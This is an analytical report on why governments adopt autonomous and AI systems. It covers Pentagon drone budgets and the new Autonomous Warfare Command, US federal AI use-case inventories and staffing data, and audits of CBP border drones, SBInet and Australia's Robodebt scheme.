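The case that American forces need cheap, partly autonomous drones is much stronger than the paperwork for this request. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts a drone's radio link just before the drone reaches its target, so software that can finish the attack alone is valuable. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, 2025) reported that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

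An improvement of that size lowers the cost of each hit. Suppose a $500 drone hits 15 percent of the time, so that each hit takes nearly seven drones and costs about $3,300. If a $200 guidance module raises the rate to 75 percent, each hit costs about $930. The reported rates do not come from a controlled trial, and crews may well save their better drones for easier or more valuable targets. But the module would still lower the cost per hit even if the reported rates were considerably exaggerated. A hit rate also measures results, which Maven's daily count does not.

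During the 2026 war with Iran, cheap Iranian Shahed attack drones helped close the Strait of Hormuz to tankers. The Pentagon requested $12.56 billion for 2,936 Patriot interceptors, or about $4.3 million each, and no country can afford for long to fire those at drones costing tens of thousands of dollars. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Task & Purpose about $100,000 drones destroying multimillion-dollar radars. He also argued that drones can hold dangerous positions so that soldiers do not have to.

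Production matters as much as design. Ukraine reported making about two million drones in 2024, while Replicator's total over two years was in the hundreds. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones and many of the motors, magnets and batteries used in drones made elsewhere, so in a long war China could probably replace its losses much faster than the United States could.

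The most encouraging American example is LUCAS, an attack drone that SpektreWorks engineers copied from the Shahed. It costs only about $35,000 and went from contract to combat against Iran in under a year, which is good evidence that American procurement can move quickly when commanders want something badly enough.

LUCAS is awkward evidence for a $54.6 billion request, however. It reached combat on a $30 million contract, before Congress had voted on any of the new money. Its main attraction is its price, and a drone can be cheap without being very autonomous. Buying large numbers would cost more, but at $35,000 each, the whole request would buy about 1.5 million drones.

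Rapid change can also be a reason not to buy drones in bulk. Hegseth told an audience in September that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that can adapt, and that no single type of drone wins wars. If so, drones bought in bulk this year may be out of date by the time anyone needs them. The Pentagon seems aware of this problem, since the DAWG would buy heavily in its first years and then cut back to enough orders to keep factories open. Buying heavily at first makes sense for a war that may come soon, but much less for one that may come in ten years.

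### A command for autonomous warfare

While Congress was considering the money, several offices were competing to control the drones. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon was planning a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which would sit under an existing headquarters. *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), a post for contractors on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, said a permanent command would create a home for "sustained demand" and took this as a sign that the huge request was more than "a one-time budget spike". Hurst had defended using a reconciliation bill partly by arguing that the increase was a one-time expense. The lawyers were guessing at the Pentagon's intentions, but their guess matches the growth explanation, which predicts that even if the money is temporary, the organization will last and need more.

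In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a version of the yearly defense policy bill that would permit a full combatant command for unmanned systems, led by a four-star general. Combatant commands are the top-level headquarters that direct American forces in war. A committee staffer said that Ukraine's separate drone service had partly inspired the idea, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* explains that the command would develop doctrine and joint training. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) adds that it would have special authority to test equipment and limited authority to buy it. The committee's chairman, Wicker, wrote in *Wicker Helping Military Embrace 21st Century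 Warfare* that it would mainly support the regional commands and not fight on its own.

Congress created Special Operations Command in the 1980s, over the Pentagon's objections, because the services had neglected their commandos, and it gave the command its own money for equipment. The services' treatment of drone crews supports a similar remedy now. Officers whose careers depended on drones would have a reason to argue for them against pilots and ship captains, but they would have the same reason to argue for drones that did not work.

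Others had already begun to take charge of parts of this work. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up its own autonomous warfare command in April (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). On June 29, three weeks after the Senate proposal, Hegseth signed the memo creating his portfolio manager for unmanned systems. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*, the manager has authority over nearly all of the military's drone and counter-drone programs.

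The Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the Air Force, objected to the Senate's plan for a new command. Its leaders wrote to the committee on June 30 that the command "would greatly complicate" the development, purchase and use of every service's unmanned systems, according to the association's *AFA Opposes Proposed Robotic and Autonomous Command* (2026). They may be right, since another headquarters means another set of approvals, but the Air Force also has more to lose than most from a new command.

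Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it would have "service-like authorities" and would both buy and operate drones. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare for the command. Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's office for working with technology startups, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Hegseth also began introducing new job specialties for drone operators in each service, much as General White had created a separate career for missile officers in 1958.

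In the same speech he announced a project to look further into the future of warfare, with Elon Musk and Anduril's co-founder Palmer Luckey among its directors. Both men's companies stand to gain from the Pentagon's drone spending. Replicator had selected an Anduril drone, and Musk's companies submitted one of the successful proposals in a $100 million drone-swarm contest that the DAWG helped to launch. Their advice, like that of the technology executives in the Army Reserve, may be good as well as self-interested.

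The services responded at once. Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that an Army memo dated October 1 ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Two weeks later, Hegseth said every service would set up a component of the new command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

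The latest step is a one-page memo dated November 30, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. West and Strasiser are to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by the end of December, and the Pentagon is to nominate a commander by January 7. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. A full combatant command needs a new law, but if Congress does not pass one, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

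According to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, the command's start-up funds were to come from a reconciliation bill whose passage was already in doubt in October. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that he could imagine only a smaller bill to cover the cost of operations in Venezuela and Iran. Over the summer Republicans had discussed a bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mostly to replace munitions.

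As of early December, the realistic proposals for the DAWG range from $1 billion to about $4 billion. The upper figure assumes that the Senate's extra $3 billion would be added to the amount requested. Even $4 billion would be 18 times the group's 2026 budget. But the Senate appropriators have spread their drone funding across the services, so the new command would have to ask the services for help.

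### Need, growth or inertia

The timing of the DAWG request is partly consistent with mission need, since it came soon after Iran's drones had shown what they could do to American forces and their partners. But drones had been demonstrating the same danger in Ukraine for years, and the Pentagon's whole request for 2027 was 44 percent larger than its 2026 budget. Because the danger and the money increased together, the timing does little to show which of them drove the request.

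The split between the two budgets is a better clue. The Pentagon set aside less than a tenth of one percent of its regular budget for the DAWG and left the rest of the DAWG's funding to a reconciliation bill that might never pass. In June its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that if the bill failed, the department would "make other trade-offs" against its most expensive weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Giving up other weapons to pay for drones would be strong evidence of need. Four months later, however, Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

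The Pentagon plainly needed Patriot interceptors, yet it also left funding for most of them to the reconciliation bill. Relying on that bill for the drones therefore doesn't show that nobody wanted them.

So far, the Pentagon has added drones without shrinking the rest of the force. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would raise the limits on active-duty troops by about 40,000 in the same year. The Pentagon did propose cuts to the Army's crewed Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters, which a service interested only in growth would have resisted. But Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) reports that two House committees voted to restore money, raising the Army's aircraft purchases by 27 and 47 percent over the request. The force grows when Congress restores old equipment while the Pentagon adds new equipment, even if neither intended that result.

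The Pentagon has a poor record on measuring results. It has kept Replicator's numbers secret, and the DAWG's director told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his group had "served as a critical proof of concept" without giving the figures outsiders would need to judge that claim. Keeping the numbers from China is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but Congress can receive them in private. The Senate committee's bill would hold back some of the DAWG's money until the Pentagon delivers overdue reports. Miller and Moe thought a sponsor could protect itself with this kind of demand for information. The new command's mission statement includes one goal that auditors could check, "winning the cost exchange", by comparing each drone's cost with that of what it destroys or of the missile it replaces.

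When Replicator ended, the Pentagon kept the portfolio under a new name and requested about 100 times as much money as it had sought for Replicator in 2025. A bureaucratic incentive to grow easily explains that request. The defense is that Replicator failed because the services would not pay for it, so a better-funded and more powerful office was the right way to overcome their inertia. LUCAS partly supports this defense by showing that the drones themselves can work. The defense would be more convincing if the Pentagon had first requested a few billion dollars and shown what the DAWG could do with it.

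The Army reacted fastest. It ordered its new command the day after Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which did not yet have a commander, a budget or any drones, so the Army can't have been learning from its results. The Army may simply have been obeying Hegseth, who wanted a component in every service, but rivalry probably also played a part, because a service that runs its own component has a better chance of keeping its own drones.

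## What AI inventories and staffing records show about civilian agencies

Most civilian agencies have to publish a yearly list of the AI they use. President Trump ordered these use-case inventories in December 2020, and Congress wrote them into law two years later. They are the best public record of AI in the US government, though they contain little about why an agency wanted a system.

### What the inventories count

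*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to list every use of AI that they are developing, testing or running, along with those they retired in the past year. It exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research. Agencies can report each of 20 common uses, such as summarizing long documents, once for the whole agency instead of office by office.

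Each entry describes the problem the AI is meant to solve and the benefits the agency expects. Agencies are not asked to report what the system costs, how many people's work it does, or whether the expected benefits occurred. A chatbot for 10,000 employees and one scientist's program for sorting images can therefore each count as one entry. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as separate uses of AI, while others left them out.

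Valerie Wirtschafter's Brookings study, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), found that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the one-year growth at 105 percent because it started from an early count for 2024 of 1,757. The government technology news site FedScoop reported that several agencies had missed the reporting deadline that year and that the updated total was 2,133.

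Even the lower growth figure overstates the change. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). It had started listing research projects that it used to leave out. Without NASA, the total grew by about 51 percent. The Energy Department's list more than quadrupled to 340, and its earlier totals had also risen and fallen as the definition of research changed. Excluding both agencies, growth was about 40 percent.

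Older counts changed just as oddly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found about 1,200 uses for fiscal 2022, of which only about 200 were in operation, while Brookings counts 710 for 2023. The two counts may not cover the same entries, but agencies are unlikely to have dropped two fifths of their AI uses just as chatbots were becoming popular.

Some of the growth is surely real. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 at the 11 agencies it examined. A change in reporting rules is unlikely to explain a ninefold increase in the use of such a new technology. But agencies were still planning, buying or developing more than half of those 282 uses.

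### Large agencies, pilots and contractors

Agencies with more than 15,000 employees reported 76 percent of all AI uses in 2025, up from 69 percent the year before. They averaged 211 uses each, compared with five at agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees. These counts do not show that large agencies are more inclined to adopt AI, because they are not adjusted for agency size. An agency with 100,000 employees and 211 uses would have about two uses per thousand employees, while one with 500 employees and five uses would have ten.

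Nearly 60 percent of the uses for which agencies reported a stage were still in development or a pilot. All three explanations can account for that. An agency that needs a system should test it before relying on it, one that wants to look modern can get most of the publicity from a pilot, and a timid one may never move beyond the pilot. Following individual projects for several years would help distinguish these explanations, but some large departments, including Health and Human Services and State, left out the identification numbers that would make this easy.

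About 9 percent of the entries were retired systems, which suggests that agencies do stop using some of their AI, but the form has no field for the reason. A retired system may have failed, or the agency may have replaced it with a bigger one.

Contractors were involved in developing 72 percent of the deployed systems for which agencies reported who developed them. Among projects not yet deployed, the split between contractors and in-house teams was roughly even. Wirtschafter suggests this difference may arise because agencies are getting better at building their own AI, or because they can build prototypes but need outside help to deploy them. The data are limited, since agencies reported who developed the system in fewer than half of all entries.

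Sometimes a vendor initiates an agency's use of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance. The vendor added a customer service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GAO examined only 13 purchases, too few to show how common this is, but an AI system can evidently enter an agency without any official deciding that the agency needed AI or that it would help the agency grow.

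### Missing information about risk

OMB requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies gave this label to 445 uses in 2025, nearly half of them at Veterans Affairs. They must report whether they tested such a system before deploying it, whether they monitor it, and how people can appeal. More than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of this information. Wirtschafter counted a safeguard as missing if the agency was still working on it after deploying the system.

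These gaps count against the idea that agencies adopt AI purely from need, because an agency that cares about results should want to know whether a system works before using it on the public. But a blank field may mean that the agency did the testing and neglected the paperwork. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had described its precautions in more detail in 2024. She thought the department might still be taking the same care and just publishing less about it.

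Agencies also have some freedom to decide which systems get the label. The Biden administration applied its safeguards to AI that could "significantly influence" a decision, a broader standard than "principal basis". Wirtschafter matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had moved 32 out of the riskier category and eight into it. Two offices in the Justice Department gave opposite labels to what appears to be the same program, which predicts whether prisoners will commit new crimes.

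James Q. Wilson's account of agency independence suggests that officials will avoid a label that brings closer supervision. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring their high-impact systems into compliance or stop using them, and around that time several changed their inventories, in some cases by removing the high-impact label. But agencies cited the new standard for more than half of the 32 downgrades, and some of those decisions must have been correct. The government's personnel office has since read the standard narrowly too. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports the office's view that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact.

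### Orders, counting and imitation

The number of AI uses could rise even if no agency needed AI or expected to grow by using it, because the White House has told agencies to adopt it. In an April 2025 memo, OMB ordered each agency to appoint a chief AI officer to champion its AI goals and to set aside resources for those goals.

The way OMB counts AI uses adds to this pressure. The memo, in a copy published by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, makes the chief AI officer responsible both for promoting AI and for keeping the inventory that outsiders use to measure its adoption. In its reporting rules, OMB also tells agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when they are unsure about an entry. This rule is sensible for openness, but it makes the total a poor measure of agencies' enthusiasm for AI.

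The Small Business Administration's inspector general also told the agency that it needed a strategy for generative AI, a board to govern AI, and better labels for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Congress and GAO had already criticized the agency over AI.

Agencies may also copy one another. Pieroni and Rossello Roig, whose model of a growth-seeking agency director includes AI, cite research by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell on why organizations come to resemble each other. Outside pressure, imitation and shared professional standards can all spread a practice, whether or not it improves efficiency. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies gave a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. But the White House was urging them to do so, and that August GSA announced government-wide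 agreements with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The purchases therefore don't show whether agencies were copying one another, following the White House or choosing what was convenient, since each would have led to much the same result.

Agencies can also stop using a system because they are ordered to. Anthropic's Claude appeared 25 times in the 2025 inventories. After the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the administration told agencies to stop using its software. The next inventory may therefore list some systems that agencies retired even though they worked well.

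### Cautious managers and smaller staffs

Wirtschafter's 11 interviews with current and former employees of eight agencies suggest that inertia is strong. Several technologists who had successfully expanded a pilot said they had needed a supervisor who explicitly allowed them to experiment. White House directives often helped them justify doing so. Some senior officials did not understand the technology, while others were interested but had no money to spare from more urgent work.

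These are mostly the views of people who wanted to build things, and a manager who seems timid to a technologist may have good reasons for caution. But agencies themselves described similar obstacles to GAO. Officials at 10 of 12 agencies said that existing federal policies, such as those on privacy, could hinder generative AI, and seven agencies reported trouble funding it.

New money does not always help, because agencies may avoid it if they object to the conditions. The Technology Modernization Fund, a central pool for technology projects, generally expects agencies to repay its awards from future savings or appropriations. Wirtschafter thinks uncertainty about repayment may discourage them from applying. In the economic models, an official who wants slack would dislike having to repay an award because repayment draws attention to the savings. The requirement might also deter an honest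 official just as much, since the savings might never appear.

The administration has also linked AI to job cuts through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Wirtschafter suggests that this may have made agencies more hesitant. Hesitation would make sense for managers whose standing depends on headcount, and even more for employees whom the software might replace. The inventories omit DOGE's own AI projects, so they cannot show whether those projects had a different effect.

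Job cuts can also push agencies toward AI. Will (2026) reported this view from a technology official at the Agriculture Department in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. An agency that has lost staff may really need the software to keep up with its work, but only because the people who used to do it are gone. It also has fewer employees to catch the software's mistakes.

There is little sign so far that AI has helped agencies add staff. They posted 318 technical job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024. From the start of 2025 to early March 2026, they posted only 160 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. These counts are weak evidence against the growth explanation, because the administration was shrinking the workforce and an AI office that wanted to grow might have been unable to hire anyone.

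### Changes in the mix of jobs

Staffing records cover a longer period than most of the inventories. Pieroni and Rossello Roig used 23 quarters of federal employment data, from early 2019 to late 2024, to see how agencies' workforces changed. They gave each occupation a fixed score for "AI exposure", which measures how much AI could in principle affect its tasks, by replacing workers or helping them. An agency's exposure is the average score of its employees.

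They then compared quarterly changes in exposure with changes in the shares of two groups of staff: routine (administrative, clerical and blue-collar workers) and expert (professional and technical workers). A rise in exposure of one standard deviation, or about 0.07 on their scale, was associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the routine share and a rise of 1.5 points in the expert share. They adjusted these figures for changes in pay, agency size, and employees' age, education, length of service and type of appointment. Without the adjustments for age, education, service and appointment, the fall was 2.2 points and the rise was 2.0.

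The data do not show that AI is replacing clerks and creating work for experts. Because each job's score is fixed, an agency's exposure can change only if its mix of jobs does. Suppose an office has 50 maintenance workers, whose job scores 0, and 50 lawyers, whose job scores 1. Its exposure is 0.5. If ten maintenance workers retire and the office hires ten lawyers, exposure rises to 0.6. The routine share falls from 50 to 40 percent and the expert share rises from 50 to 60 percent, even if nobody in the office has ever used AI.

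Pieroni and Rossello Roig state that they are measuring shifts between occupations, not the use of AI. They got similar results with a different set of exposure scores. But when they defined experts as the best-paid quarter of employees, the association with exposure became negative, which they attribute to the many managers in that group.

Individual agencies' histories also suggest other causes. Veterans Affairs moved steadily toward more exposed jobs, while Agriculture and the Interior showed no clear trend. The Army's civilian workforce made a sudden jump in 2020, probably because of a reorganization or a change in how it classified jobs. Generative AI tools became widely available in late 2022, about two thirds of the way through the period, and the data end before the cuts of 2025.

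The results therefore cannot test the model in which a director wants a larger agency. That would require knowing how much AI each agency bought and whether the purchase helped it get more resources. A shift from clerks to experts would also fit mission need or Dunleavy's bureau-shaping. An agency that hired a contractor to clean its buildings would show the same shift without automating anything.

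### Records that could separate the motives

A better test would follow an office's budget, staff and output from before it adopted a system until well afterward. Suppose an office with 100 employees and a budget of $12 million decides 60,000 benefit claims a year, at a cost of $200 per claim. It then buys software that should let 80 people do the same work. The table shows four possible results two years later.

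| Budget | Staff | Claims decided | Cost per claim | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 80 | 60,000 | $167 | Need, with the savings returned to the sponsor |
| $12.5 million | 100 | 75,000 | $167 | Need, if there was a backlog of claims |
| $12.5 million | 100 | 60,000 | $208 | Slack, or software that does not work |
| $14 million | 110 | 60,000 | $233 | Growth, unless the claims became harder |

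Researchers would also have to count wrong decisions, since an office can easily decide more claims by taking less care over each one. They would need to compare offices using the software with similar offices that had not yet adopted it, to allow for new laws, pay raises or a recession that changed every office's workload. An agency could provide this comparison cheaply by first introducing a system in a few randomly chosen offices.

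Some of the necessary figures may already exist. OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) required large agencies to report on their technology every month until October 2026. Those reports could help if they separate AI from other spending. That may be difficult, since officials told GAO they found the costs of AI hard to understand. GAO also found that four agencies, including Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security, were not systematically recording what they learned from buying AI. Officials said their agencies' policies did not require it, and all four agencies have agreed to change those policies.

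## Audits and inquiries into automated systems in civilian agencies

When an agency keeps poor records of what a system costs and achieves, an auditor or public inquiry may later have to reconstruct them. Their findings are strong evidence about motives, because investigators can demand internal documents and often question officials under oath. The Australian royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, obtained 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

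Inquiries can still give a distorted picture, since governments rarely investigate software that works. If 10 of an agency's 100 systems fail, and investigators examine 8 of the failures and 2 of the successes, 80% of the systems they examine will be failures, compared with 10% of all the agency's systems. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes early warnings look clearer than they did at the time. Inquiries are therefore better at explaining why an agency adopted a particular bad system than at showing how common bad systems are.

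Audits and inquiries can distinguish motives that look the same in budget data. An agency may adopt a system to gain a larger budget, to save its sponsor money, to collect money from the public, or because a minister told it to.

| Motive | Who gets the money | What investigators should find |
|---|---|---|
| A larger budget | The agency | Plans to expand whatever the results |
| Savings promised to the sponsor | The treasury | Large savings estimates, with obstacles left out |
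| Revenue | Whoever may spend the fines | More fines, and little interest in errors |
| Obedience to ministers | Possibly nobody | Instructions that officials followed despite doubts |

### The border agency's drones

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began testing drones on the southwestern border in fiscal 2004 and had committed about $360 million to them by 2013. Its fleet consisted of ten Predator Bs, unarmed versions of the military's Reaper. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General examined the program in *U.S. Customs and Border Protection's Unmanned Aircraft System Program* (2014).

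CBP had planned four 16-hour patrols every day, or 23,296 flight hours in fiscal 2013. Its drones flew 5,102 hours, 22 percent of the plan. CBP mainly blamed its budget, which did not cover enough crews and spare parts. The auditors added that bad weather alone made its long-term goal of flying around the clock unrealistic.

The auditors also found that each flight hour cost $12,255, about five times CBP's figure of $2,468. CBP had counted fuel, satellite links and maintenance but left out pilots, equipment and overhead, partly because other accounts paid for them. It objected that the auditors had included depreciation on the aircraft and the full value of its contracts, including amounts it had not paid. Without the depreciation and unpaid amounts, an hour would still have cost about $10,250.

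A manager can use CBP's lower figure to decide whether to fly one more hour, since CBP pays the pilots' salaries either way. But Congress needs the full cost to decide whether to buy more drones or spend the money on crewed aircraft and ground sensors.

The drones' results were hard to measure, and small where CBP had figures. CBP credited the drones with 2,161 of the 120,939 arrests of border crossers around Tucson in fiscal 2013, and with 111 of 154,453 in the Rio Grande Valley. Border agents in Arizona told the auditors that ground equipment would probably have detected the people the drones found. CBP had expected drones to cut the cost of watching each mile of border by 25 to 50 percent, but it never tracked that cost. It had also expected drones to check ground-sensor alarms so that agents didn't have to, but the auditors could confirm only six such cases that year.

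CBP replied that a drone's job is to detect people, so detections are a fairer measure than arrests. This is a reasonable point, because a drone cannot arrest anyone. But detections can be as misleading as the number of targets Maven processes. In March 2013 a CBP field command limited the drones' best radar to a small part of Arizona, where agents were more likely to catch the people it found. Detections fell from 12,968 on the 83 flights before the change to 5,456 on the 93 flights after it. The auditors wanted CBP to lift the restriction. The field command may have had the better argument, since detecting people does not help stop them if no agent can reach them.

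Auditors can overstate their case too. The auditors accepted that U.S. Customs and Border Protection's drones contributed to border security, but the inspector general's press release said otherwise. AIN's *IG Slams U.S. Customs and Border Protection Drone Program* (2015) quotes the release as saying there was "no evidence that the drones contribute to a more secure border". Anyone who read only the release would have thought the program worthless, but the auditors had found it expensive, underused and unproven.

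The best evidence of a growth motive is CBP's plan to buy 14 more drones when it couldn't staff the ones it had. Its air office drafted the plan in February 2012. On April 4 the office told auditors working on an earlier report that it did not intend to add drones unless a higher authority directed it to. Two days later its contracting officer approved the plan. By November the office was proposing to add $443 million to an existing contract to buy and support the drones.

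Officials later said a 2008 departmental memo might require them to expand the drone fleet, but the memo allowed CBP up to 24 drones without requiring it to buy them all. Compliance with the memo is therefore a poor explanation for the purchase plan. Savings and revenue are also poor explanations, since CBP did not track savings and the drones were not meant to raise revenue. The pursuit of a larger budget fits best, because the plan assumed that new or supplemental funds would pay for the aircraft, as they had before. However, if Congress pays for aircraft more readily than for crews, even an agency that cares about its mission may accept aircraft it cannot fully use and hope to get the crews later.

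By the time of the 2014 audit, CBP said it did not plan to buy more drones, except to replace one that had crashed, and would first make better use of its fleet. Magnuson reported in *DHS budget request has little for maligned border drone program* that the department then requested little new money for drones.

In *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018), Abigail Hall and Christopher Coyne argue that governments develop tools of surveillance and control in foreign wars and later use them on their own citizens. They see domestic drones as an example. They say the tools return through people trained to use them, organizations that want new work for them, and existing equipment. CBP's radar came as existing equipment. The Defense Department lent it to CBP in 2011, and CBP bought two more for $16.8 million in fiscal 2013 and planned to have six. CBP also flew drones for the FBI, the Texas police and Minnesota's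 natural resources department, so the technology spread beyond the border.

This history supports Hall and Coyne's account of how drones came into domestic use better than it supports their suspicion of the motives. War had made the drones available, but CBP still had to decide that they were worth having. Its first study had found that drones could stay in the air longer than its crewed aircraft, which is a respectable reason to want them.

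### The virtual fence

CBP had already had a more expensive failure with SBInet, a network of surveillance towers that the Department of Homeland Security hired Boeing to build in September 2006. The towers' cameras and radars were meant to give agents a single live picture of the border. The system was barely autonomous, since agents would decide what to do about anyone it detected.

GAO criticized SBInet in two 2010 reports titled *Secure Border Initiative*. Testers found about 1,300 defects between March 2008 and July 2009, generally faster than engineers could fix them. Staff rewrote about 70 percent of the procedures for key tests while running them. The department also reduced the planned coverage from the whole southwestern border to 387 miles, and relaxed its standards so far that the system could pass while identifying less than half of what crossed.

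Officials lowered the standard for SBInet until the troubled system could meet it, whereas the Air Force may have set too strict a standard for its intercontinental missile. A requirement protects the sponsor only if the agency cannot easily raise or lower it.

Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano canceled SBInet in January 2011. It had cost nearly $1 billion and covered 53 miles of Arizona, or almost $19 million a mile, although much of that money had gone into development.

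Obedience explains the start of SBInet better than it explains the drones. In May 2006, four months before the contract, President George W. Bush promised on national television to build a high-tech border. Officials had a deadline and a slogan but no settled design, and the department's deputy secretary had invited contractors to tell it how to do its business. The department welcomed a larger budget, but the president's promise would have led to a contract whether or not officials wanted the department to grow. The fence was not meant to earn revenue, and saving money was not its main appeal.

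Napolitano's decision shows that a civilian agency can stop a large system, though in this case the agency kept its territory and some of the money. She replaced SBInet with simpler equipment for Arizona, including mobile cameras, towers and more use of drones. As with DARPA's land vehicle, stopping was easier because the money could be spent on something else.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which cost little to run per case, compared the fortnightly income that welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported, the government asked for an explanation and demanded money back if the person could not disprove the figure.

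Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the other half. Averaged over the year, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate A$13,000 of unreported income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. Many people on benefits have irregular work, so the error was predictable.

The scheme was also unlawful. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The scheme came from officials at the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. According to the royal commission, as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), the wider package containing the scheme was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

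The National Anti-Corruption Commission's later report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), traced how the proposal got past the lawyers. The commission investigated six people referred by the royal commission and questioned more than 40 witnesses. Human Services sent the proposal to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, on February 12, 2015. He authorized further work on February 20, and a cabinet committee approved the scheme on March 25, which left less than six weeks in all to settle the design, the law and the savings.

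During those weeks Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, told his counterparts at Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging. The commission found that he knew averaging would be central to it and that he meant to mislead them. The paper that went to the cabinet committee mentioned neither averaging nor the need for new legislation. Changing the law would have delayed the savings, and the government did not control the Senate.

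The ministers had little chance of noticing a legal problem with the scheme. It was one of 51 social services proposals in that year's budget, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. Its members mostly read summaries by the finance department and relied on officials to have checked the law. In Niskanen's model the sponsor doesn't know what a service costs, whereas here the sponsor didn't know whether the service was legal.

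Officials had a second chance to stop Robodebt when the public criticized it. In early 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled that investigation. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. It continued until the government's top legal adviser said in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply. The government later canceled the debts and repaid the money. Robodebt had cost about A$971 million and saved about A$406 million.

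The two inquiries disagree about how much ministers were to blame. In the preface to its report, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted, the royal commission deplored the lengths to which officials had gone "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". It also thought that Morrison had wanted to avoid new legislation. He told the anti-corruption commission that he had never said so, and every official who gave it evidence on the point agreed. The anti-corruption commission cleared him and three others, and instead blamed an unrealistic timetable, ignorance of welfare law, and a senior official who pressed her staff to deliver the scheme on time and within its early cost predictions.

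There is little evidence that officials were carrying out ministers' orders, though witnesses with reputations to protect may not remember a minister's wishes accurately. Officials seem to have guessed what would please ministers and then hidden the reasons ministers might not like it. Some also sincerely believed that the automated averaging was no different from a practice their department had long used as a last resort.

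A simple model of pleasing the sponsor explains this behavior. Let C be the credit an official gets for offering a saving, L the loss if the sponsor discovers a fatal problem with it, and p the chance of discovery while the official is still in the job. An official who cares only about a career will offer the saving if

C > pL.

If the credit is worth 10, the loss 40 and the chance of discovery 20 percent, the official goes ahead because the expected loss is only 8. This calculation does not depend on agency growth. Robodebt operated for about four years before the decisive legal advice, long enough for many officials to have moved on.

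Budget growth explains Robodebt less well. If the scheme had succeeded, Human Services would have paid out less in benefits, which officials trying to maximize their total budget should dislike. Dunleavy's distinction weakens this point, since officials may care little about money they pass on, and the department did get funds to run the scheme. But a department that mainly wanted those funds would have had good reason to request more investigators. Human Services instead proposed software that could raise debts without investigators, and used the expected savings to argue for it.

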